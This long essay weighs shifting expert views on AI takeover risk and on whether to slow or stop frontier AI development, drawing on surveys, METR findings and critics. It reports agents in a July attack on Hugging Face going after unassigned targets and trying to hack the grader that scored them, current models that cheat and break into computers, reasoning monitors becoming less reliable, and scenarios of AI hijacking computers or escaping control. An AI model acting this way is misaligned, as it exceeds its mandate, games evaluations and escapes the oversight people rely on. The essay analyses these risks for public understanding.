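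Christiano's timelines had changed a lot. A few years earlier, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel had described them as relatively modest, with a 15 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. Christiano's estimate of the danger probably rose by less. In April 2023, his blog post *My views on "doom"* had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. The coin-flip estimate is not directly comparable with that figure, because it assumes the fastest and easiest development.

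He attributed his alarm partly to recent advances in mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that mathematics had advanced more in October, with AI doing much of the work, than in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if research on AI itself sped up in the same way, though he acknowledged that AI research is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. He also said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past cases could supply the probability, so his numbers are expert judgements.

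Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published his own warning on 22 November. In January 2025, when he ran the data company Scale AI, he had bought a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reported that he could now hardly imagine people controlling AI that improved itself without limits, and that he opposed a "handover" of society to it. His reasoning resembled Christiano's. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had just proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem. Wang thought that AI research required much less intellect than the proof, so AI would soon be able to do it too.

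Social media users pointed out that Wang was taking part in the race he criticised. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) noted that he had not proposed any specific change of course. Wang defended Meta's record the next day, citing the delay to Muse and Zuckerberg's call for every lab to devote most of its computing power to customers rather than to self-improving AI. That would leave less computing power for the self-improvement Wang feared, and it would also suit Meta, which has billions of users to serve.

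Altman's position changed again in November. In an interview reported in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he said it would be "very bad" if companies and the world treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it went far enough beyond human understanding. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him.

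The idea was less new for OpenAI than that remark suggests. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), the company's leaders had already suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. Altman had let the idea drop, then returned to it and added a limit on the level of intelligence.

Amodei published a second essay on pacing that same day. He proposed legislation and announced that Anthropic was delaying the start of training for its next model. But Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quoted his view, unchanged since 2023, that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

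### Those who grew more hopeful and those who did not move

Some scientists who had given early warnings were becoming more hopeful about a remedy. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton suggested that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts. He pointed out that a baby can get its way with its far more intelligent mother because she cares about it. Nobody yet knew how to do this, and he kept a high estimate of the danger. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reported that Hinton did not think 10 per cent unreasonable.

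Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, told Fortune in January 2026 that he had become considerably more optimistic over the previous year. He credited research at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025, on AI that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Such an AI could predict whether another system's next action was likely to cause harm, and a company could then block that action. His optimism depended on the research succeeding, and he gave the interview before the events of the summer.

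Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, did not change his mind about the risk of human extinction. He accepted that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and misinformation, according to Antena 3, but he saw no credible way for it to wipe out humanity in the near term. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, did not change his view either. He opposed Anthropic's approach to regulation in 2025 and, in November 2026, its plan for legislation.

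### What the companies stood to gain

Sacks attributed the warnings to regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quoted his accusation that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was pursuing a regulatory strategy based on "fear-mongering". After Amodei's second pacing essay, Sacks described how the strategy might work. Required audits have fixed costs, which a large company can spread over large sales. A million-dollar audit is a small expense for Anthropic but could put a start-up with ten employees out of business.

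This is a reasonable objection to the design of a law, but it has less bearing on whether the danger exists, because a safety rule can favour large companies and still prevent accidents. Regulatory capture is also a poor explanation for Altman's record. OpenAI was already one of the largest AI companies in May 2025, when he argued against the kind of approval scheme that would have burdened smaller rivals most. His remedies have followed the political mood more closely. He opposed strict rules when Washington wanted to win a race, and called for limits after Democratic victories in the midterm elections, which The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported had made safety laws more likely. OpenAI's own accidents happened between those two statements, so politics may not be the whole explanation.

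Amodei's critics can point to Anthropic's share sale, because a warning that AI is immensely powerful can also advertise it. In early December 2025, less than two months before the first of his 2026 essays, Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* said that the company had hired a law firm to prepare for a listing. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. His second pacing essay followed 11 days later. All four essays appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares or had just sold them.

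The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. That counts against theidea that the alarm was meant to sell shares, since a prospectus is written for investors. He also thought that the company had presented AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan, and had committed to very little pacing unless the rest of the industry joined in. An earlier draft did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. But companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the phrase is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

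Anthropic's draft prospectus raises a different doubt, about whether the company acts on its leaders' warnings. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that in the draft Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to stay competitive. Anthropic had also disclosed that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July. Albergotti judged in 2025 that Amodei and Clark were not faking their fears. He is probably right, but people who sincerely fear a danger can still misjudge its size or spend little on preventing it.

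Some of the warnings predate the companies. In 2023 a senator read back to Altman his own warning about superhuman machine intelligence from February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely, and NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon had left Anthropic before his equity vested. Commercial interest cannot explain why people hold a belief that costs them money, but it may still explain when a company publicises that belief and which remedy it prefers.

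### What the delays cost and who can check them

Companies that slow down at their own expense give better evidence of concern than companies that only issue warnings. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Brockman added in the interview with Business Today that the company had halted a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. These steps are good evidence that OpenAI thought it had a problem, but weaker evidence that it foresaw one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) linked the pause to a series of security incidents, so OpenAI may only have been repairing the damage.

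Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training a new model, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Amodei said the delay did not follow a particular incident. He called a delay of at least six weeks "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend it if safety work went badly. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day.

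Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* was more critical. It pointed out that no outsider had seen the original November date or would see when pretraining began, and that Anthropic would decide for itself when its safety work was good enough. Anthropic had also released new models ten days before the share sale, so the delay had not affected the products that currently bring in money. The article took the rise in the share price as a sign that investors did not regard the six-week delay as a cost, but conceded that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

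He also argued that the delay was old news. Anthropic had told investors on 26 October that it was delaying pretraining for more than a month to protect its models from theft, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported. The two announcements probably describe the same delay, though Anthropic has not confirmed it. If they do, the delay was already public, but its disclosure in a prospectus makes it more credible, because a company risks legal penalties for false statements there. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that such delays could reduce revenue and let rivals get ahead.

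In a rare outside check, Anthropic let researchers from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examine internal data and interview staff that autumn. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had a year earlier, and they believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Their findings support what Amodei and Pachocki wrote about speed, but they do not verify the delay and cannot show whether faster progress will end in a loss of control.

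The technologists who spoke in autumn 2026 did not reach their views independently either. Altman replied to Amodei within hours. Wang published hours after a second essay by Pachocki and admitted that other labs' leaders had already made many of his points. Most of them were reacting to the same break-in and the same mathematical results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be. It is stronger evidence where each company has seen the problem in its own models, as with Pachocki's finding about monitoring, but most of that evidence remains inside the companies.

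### What AI researchers said in surveys

A survey can show whether the views of a few famous people differ from those of the rest of their field. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences. Between June and August 2022, 738 people took part, and in October 2023, 2,778 did. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

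In the 2022 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. The 2023 survey moved that date to 2047. In both surveys, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

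Concern about extinction was common among researchers well before 2026, though most put the chance far below 50%. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but most wanted more research on reducing the risks.

These numbers may not represent the whole field, because only about 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and those who worry about AI may have been readier to answer. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but when Grace and her colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so researchers' forecasts of dates are evidently rough guesses.

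The 2023 survey's fieldwork also ended almost three years before the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot show whether ordinary researchers have since changed their views as much as Christiano or Pachocki. The median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5 per cent even though the expected dates for powerful AI moved 13 years closer, which suggests that researchers can expect powerful AI sooner without thinking disaster more likely.

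## The case for slowing or stopping AI development

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts disagreed about whether slower progress would be better for humanity. People who want slower progress also disagree about how far to go. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants developers to slow down so that safety work can catch up. Others don't believe it can catch up at any pace the industry would accept, so they want developers to stop trying to build superintelligence.

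### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

Amodei gave two reasons in September 2026. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process could move too fast for people to understand and control the results, which is a different concern from people neglecting oversight.

Amodei's second reason was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had assigned them. By his account, agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have hijacked computers across the internet and caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not treat the attack as one company's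 failure, because other developers, including Anthropic, had had similar but milder incidents.

Rapid progress and disobedient agents are more worrying together than separately, because agents that don't do what their developers intended can do more harm as they become more capable. Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover within 6 to 12 months assumes that capability will rise while these faults remain, but he gives no measurement of how quickly developers are fixing them.

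Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat and break into computers, so researchers can reproduce these failures, look for their causes and test remedies. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

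The argument depends on when the extra time comes. Slowing down now would give researchers longer to study today's informative models before the next generation arrives. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed today's models by six months without giving researchers any longer to study them. The argument's weak point is that people outside the laboratories also need time. Amodei says that pacing would allow more public deliberation, and governments could have used six months for that in 2023 too, although they could not yet have seen what form the dangers would take.

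Extra time also helps only if companies spend it on safety. In July, Anthropic was giving safety only a small share of its research computing power, so extra time could easily go to building products instead.

Another difficulty is what researchers call overhang. If a company stops training large models for a year but keeps buying chips and improving its methods, its next model may make most of the delayed progress in one jump. People would then face a larger change with less experience of the intermediate steps. To prevent this, a slowdown has to cover enough of the research, which makes it more expensive and harder to verify.

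Amodei recognizes that delaying AI could do harm. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so by his estimate, many people could die because of a one-year delay. He would still accept the delay because he thinks it would greatly reduce a much larger danger.

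### The arithmetic of delay

The longer safety work takes, the more AI capabilities change before it is finished. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) during a safety process that lasts *T* months.

Estimates from mid-2026 put *d* at about four months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, during a three-month test, and by a factor of 2^(24/4), or 64, during the two years a legislature might take to pass a law. If the best model could complete one-hour tasks when the legislators began, its successor could complete 64-hour tasks, about eight working days each, by the time they finished.

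| Length of the safety process | Growth if the horizon doubles every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 64 times | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 24 months | 4,096 times | 64 times | 8 times |

Halving the pace of progress doubles *d*, which replaces each growth factor with its square root. The growth factor over two years falls from 64 to 8, but the factor over three months falls only from 1.7 to 1.3. A slowdown therefore helps slow institutions, such as legislatures and courts, much more than it helps a company's testing team, which works in weeks.

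A three-month test can find a model's faults because the model does not change during the test. But by the end of the test, the developer may already be using a newer, more capable model internally that the testers have not examined.

A 64-fold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete does not make it 64 times as dangerous. A model that can spend eight days reconciling a company's accounts may threaten nobody. Danger is more likely to rise in steps, for example when a model first becomes able to carry out a whole break-in without help, and the horizon might double several times between steps. The trend also might not continue for two years, so the 4,096 in the table illustrates the effect of repeated doubling and is not a forecast.

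Oversight can also speed up. If new monitoring tools allowed the length of task that people could check to double every *s* months, the gap between capability and oversight would grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d* − *T*/*s*) over *T* months, and would stay constant if *s* equalled *d*. AI could supply some of those tools. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, predicted that well-directed AI systems would be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. But while METR has measured *d*, there is no established measure of *s*, and better monitoring software would not make legislatures vote sooner.

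### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Outsiders can test Amodei's first reason only in part, because the newest models and the records of how they were built are inside the companies. The best evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

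METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had made roughly two years of earlier progress in one. METR's overall judgement was looser. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its researchers wrote that they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement.)

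The result also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reported that METR's alternative analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) added another of METR's caveats, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make even ordinary progress afterwards look fast.

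The index covers only "well-specified tasks", which a computer can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani reported METR's warning that the speed-up might not extend to messier work. For example, a model may improve much more at making a program pass its tests than at deciding which program a hospital needs.

A faster rise in scores does not by itself show that AI caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. An analysis by Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of its four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought and improved two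 to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can therefore speed up progress a great deal even if people, rather than AI, devised it.

Anthropic's own estimates were lower than METR's. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi, and the company found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. Infobae explained that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that three of these models had finished training between July and October.

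METR's result and Anthropic's September finding conflict less than they seem to. METR's figure of 1.9 measures the whole change in pace, whatever caused it, while Anthropic asked how much of the change AI had caused. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it contributes about 0.7, so the pace with AI's contribution alone would be about 1.7 times the old one, which is a large increase but less than a doubling. Both numbers are too uncertain to say with confidence whether the true value is above or below two.

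Anthropic could have made clearer how uncertain it was about AI's effect on the speed of its research. According to the consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

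Other measures give much larger numbers because they concern individual researchers. The Indian Express reported that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small.

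Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, applied several standard economic models to this increase, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Under every model, coding agents more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he is right, the company's models might not improve twice as fast, because a researcher who writes a training program in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the computers to run it.

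Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* made a similar point before METR's report appeared. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. The writer Ramez Naam argued in September that the rate of progress had not kept climbing. Zvi conceded that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Naam and METR can both be right, because a change that has so far appeared mainly in one company's unreleased models may not show up in the trend for public ones. Todd has since extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

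Readers cannot check METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what drove the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy if speed is the danger, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's business. Zvi took METR to be hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so releasing it might not settle the matter.

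AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic substantially, but it is much less certain that the effect will keep growing. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its researchers had changed their minds about the obstacles several times and were not confident. Staff told METR that AI still helped mostly as an assistant. Zvi remarked that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that would require AI to go from assisting with the job to doing all of it soon.

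### The case for stopping

Some critics of the race accept Amodei's description of the danger but think it needs a stronger remedy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak signed it.

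Unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023, the ban on superintelligence would have no time limit, and it would let companies keep building less capable AI. It would also shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to convince scientists and the public before building superintelligence. Its weakness is that nobody can be sure before training how capable a model will be. A company could sincerely claim that its next model would not be superintelligent and be wrong. An enforceable ban would therefore have to stop development well short of superintelligence.

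The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the edge is. Häggström says that Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing to 50, when the only safe course is to stop the car. After Amodei's second essay, in which Anthropic offered to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, Häggström wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

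The two men disagree about how far ahead developers can see. A car at 50 km/h needs roughly 25 metres to stop, and one at 90 needs more than 60. If the driver can see 40 metres ahead, slowing to 50 saves his life. In Häggström's fog he can hardly see his hand, so he goes over the edge at either speed, and slowing down only postpones the fall. Amodei believes that studying current models gives developers some view of the road. In Häggström's picture they have none, and he admits that he was not trying to be generous when he chose it.

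Häggström also thinks a company should stop even if its competitors don't. He finds it obvious that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid doing so. Supporters call this position "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The leading companies are so close together that if only one stopped, it would directly delay the field only briefly. Most of the benefit would have to come from raising awareness, because a company that gave up billions of dollars might persuade governments that it meant what it said.

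The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has the most developed argument that present methods would fail. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, set it out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start from how developers make modern AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and they don't understand what goals those numbers give it.

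Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good behaviour in training is poor evidence of good goals. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful might acquire a goal that went along with helpfulness in training but later leads to different behaviour. A superintelligence with such a goal could kill people without hating them, just by taking the energy and materials they need to live.

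Engineers usually learn from failures, but developers can safely study failures only in AI that is too weak to take over. Their methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to take over, in conditions that no test has reproduced. If this is right, spending another year or two studying today's models would improve the methods for those models but give little assurance that they would work on AI capable of taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should agree to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide.

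Their argument gives good reason to doubt that success with weaker models will carry over, but it doesn't justify the near-certainty of the book's title. Unlike evolution, developers can inspect and correct what they make, however imperfectly. Capability may also rise gradually enough for them to learn something about each generation of models from the one before. Pachocki's finding that the monitoring of models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable supports MIRI's case, because it suggests that developers could lose one of their best means of inspection just as the models become more dangerous.

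### Can careful work make the risk small?

People who want to slow AI development and people who want to stop it disagree mainly about whether careful work can make the risk small. Amodei argues that the chance of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. No one can reduce the risks to zero, he wrote in November, but with the right choices "we can make them very small".

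In his reply to that essay, Zvi complained that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He granted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he wanted a reason to think the same kind of care would work on superintelligence. The track record of current models is not enough by itself, because MIRI also expects the methods to work well until models become strong enough to defeat them.

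Amodei also refuses to stop because of the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. The second reason would disappear if every country stopped together under an agreement that each could verify, so Zvi asked him whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, his dispute with the people who want to stop would mostly be about diplomacy. Otherwise, it would be about whether AI can be made safe and whether its benefits are worth the remaining risk.

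The two camps can still agree on some evidence. It would support Amodei if developers repeatedly predicted how a new model would misbehave, trained the fault out, and found that it stayed out in the next, more capable generation. MIRI would still say the decisive test was to come. If each generation got around the previous generation's safeguards in new ways, a slower schedule would look much less adequate. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but Zvi saw no explanation of why the company would notice in time.

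## The case that the danger is overstated

Amodei and the people who want AI development to stop agree that AI may soon become too powerful to control. Some of their critics think even very capable AI will change society slowly enough for people to adapt. Others doubt that present methods can produce AI able to take over, and some think slowing down would do more harm than carrying on.

### AI as normal technology

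Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that change will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They object to treating AI as a separate species that acts on its own. They say that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires no "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs" (quoted in a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*).

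*AI as Normal Technology* separates the development and adoption of AI into stages that run at different speeds. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives the example of programming. The language model is the invention, and a code editor built on it is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and people change how they work to take full advantage of it only later. Similarly, a model might learn to read hospital scans within a year, but the hospital would still have to connect it to patient records, settle who is liable for a missed tumour and retrain its staff. A better model would do little to shorten that work. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expected the effects to arrive "over a period of decades, not months or years".

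Figures on business use mostly support him. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that said they used AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI by about 2031. A time horizon that doubles every four months would have quadrupled in the same eight months. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discusses the survey data in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), as does the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (August 2026).

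McKinsey, a consultancy, found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37 per cent. Large companies were evidently adopting agents faster than firms were learning to profit from AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

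Other figures suggest much faster adoption. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It put adoption by organisations at 88 per cent, four times the Census figure. Such figures need to be compared with care, because "adoption" can mean anything from asking a chatbot for a recipe to rebuilding a bank's loan department around AI. The historian Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, thinks that people are fitting these tools into their lives in a way so normal that it is "boring even". Individuals can take up AI quickly while institutions change slowly, so the Stanford figures weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case without refuting it.

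Slow adoption protects people from harms that come with adoption, such as the loss of jobs across an industry, but much less from a break-in, which takes only one capable model. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, and no customer had to adopt anything first. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had in effect deployed the agents by running them on computers from which they could reach the internet. That would make the attack consistent with the principle, but deployment would then begin inside the laboratory, and the decades that businesses take to adapt would give nobody time to prepare.

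They make a better defence in a 2024 essay listed in *At a glance*, a guide to their work. The essay argued that making a model nobody can misuse is like making a computer nobody can use for bad things. On this view, safety depends largely on what surrounds the model. A company can limit an agent's access to its network and repair the flaws an intruder would use without a breakthrough in alignment. This is sound advice, and it would make attacks like July's harder, but it assumes that defenders can repair flaws about as fast as agents find them.

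Narayanan made one large concession in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference. He said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, but that even then no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Amodei and Pachocki think that such a break has begun, while Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter reported in August that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. That claim was based on two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

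Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be hardest to defend if models that hardly anyone had adopted began to do serious damage to well-defended targets. The Hugging Face attack showed how this could happen, though the economic damage was small. Their argument also addresses the fear that people will be unable to keep up better than the fear that they won't try, since a regulator with ten years to prepare could still do nothing.

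### The limits of present methods

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, doubts that today's methods will lead to human-level AI. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he said that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are "not a viable path" to it. These models produce text one small piece at a time by predicting what comes next, and LeCun has long argued that this causes errors to accumulate. If each step has a probability *e* of a mistake that ruins the answer, an answer of *n* steps is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1 per cent error rate, the chance of a right answer is 37 per cent for 100 steps and almost zero for 1,000.

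The formula is correct if errors are independent and the model never repairs them. But current agents often do repair them. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and try again. By the formula, a model succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69/*e* steps, so halving the rate of unrepaired errors doubles that length. The doublings in METR's time horizons suggest that developers have kept reducing this rate, at least on tasks of the kind METR uses, so the obstacle LeCun described has not been a fixed limit so far.

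LeCun's other objection, which is harder to test, is that an AI system needs a "world model" to plan well and cannot get one from text alone. People have such a model of the physical world, so they can imagine what will happen if they pull the bottom can out of a stack. He wants systems to learn from video and other sensory data by predicting the important features of what happens next. He left Meta to start a company that pursues this approach, so he also has a commercial stake in being right.

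The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable because they do well on cases like those in their training data but can fail badly on unfamiliar ones. He proposes combining them with explicit rules and symbols, as in traditional software. A payroll program with an overtime rule applies it to an employee who worked 97 hours, even if nobody has done so before. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) reported that he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

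Some earlier predictions by both men have failed. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could answer such questions by 2023. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, and models have improved greatly since. The article's complaint about reliability has held up better than the claim in its title. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents still needed human help with most of the longer tasks they completed.

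LeCun's claim about human-level intelligence also remains unrefuted, but it has become harder to test because developers now add trial-and-error training, images and tools such as calculators to the original text predictor. If such a system reached human level, LeCun could credit the additions. That might settle the scientific argument in his favour, but people would face the same danger whichever component was responsible.

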